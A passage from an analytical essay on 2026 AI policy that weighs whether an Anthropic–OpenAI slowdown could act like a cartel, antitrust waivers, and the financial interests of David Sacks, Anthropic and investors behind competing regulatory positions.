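Companies in a cartel agree to limit what they sell so that they can charge more. Anthropic and OpenAI could get some of that benefit without discussing prices. AI companies often cut prices when a rival releases a better model, and price cuts had already reduced Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter. If both companies released new models less often, each could keep charging the old price for longer.

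Chinese developers would limit what the leading companies gain from a slowdown, since customers could switch to a cheaper open model. The leaders would also lose the income from the models they postponed. A slowdown is most profitable for the company that is ahead when it begins, which is why Anthropic's request has drawn suspicion.

Constantin reports that Sacks rejected an antitrust waiver and, in the same reply, told the two companies simply to agree not to build superintelligence. Each company can slow down alone without a waiver, but antitrust law may forbid such an agreement.

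Congress could let the companies agree on safety without letting them fix prices. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reported that Congress had already written the antitrust bill the laboratories wanted. The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers an older model. It protects companies from antitrust claims when they cooperate under an agreement the government has approved and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 so that competing suppliers could coordinate deliveries of medical equipment. A safety agreement of this kind could exclude any discussion of prices and expire after a fixed period. Smaller developers would still need protection from a pact that set standards only the leading companies could meet.

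### Money on every side

Sacks co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that he held directly or through the firm, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks rejected the newspaper's suggestion that his government work served his investments. Ethics waivers let him keep some of them, though his holdings may have changed since he left the post. Investors in many young companies generally gain from cheap models and light rules, and lose if two suppliers dominate the market. Krishnan's former employer, Andreessen Horowitz, has similar interests.

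Anthropic had far more money at stake in 2026. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company suggested a worldwide slowdown days after it had filed confidentially to sell shares, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". In November it sought a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion. At $1.5 trillion, a rule that raised or lowered the company's value by 1% would gain or cost its shareholders $15 billion. EconoTimes reported that the investment firm Wedbush expected Amodei's November letter to have little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs.

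Both camps also spend on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules on AI, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. These sums show that companies on both sides expected the rules to matter to them, but not how much either side eventually spent, since most of the midterm campaign was still to come.

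*How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argued that the clumsy June order might lead the industry to ask for the approval regime Anthropic had always wanted. But a company can profit from a licensing office only if the office treats it well. Anthropic was then in court with the administration, which had just taken its best products off the market. Asking for a stronger regulator only to hurt its rivals would have been a considerable risk.

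Such interests are most useful in deciding which clauses of a proposal to read closely. Anthropic's June framework had exemptions. If the company mainly wanted to burden small rivals, it should have proposed a low threshold and no exemptions. The October draft fits a different kind of self-interest, because it would have let evaluators certify themselves and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, concludes that the company was protecting itself from the government. This motive fits only half of what Sacks means by regulatory capture, since those clauses would also benefit small developers.

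Sacks's investments give him a reason to care about rules that reach start-ups and to accept rules that bind only the largest laboratories, which is consistent with what he said about the October draft. But someone who owned no shares and valued competition could have said the same thing, so his remark can't show whether his investments or a concern for competition motivated him.
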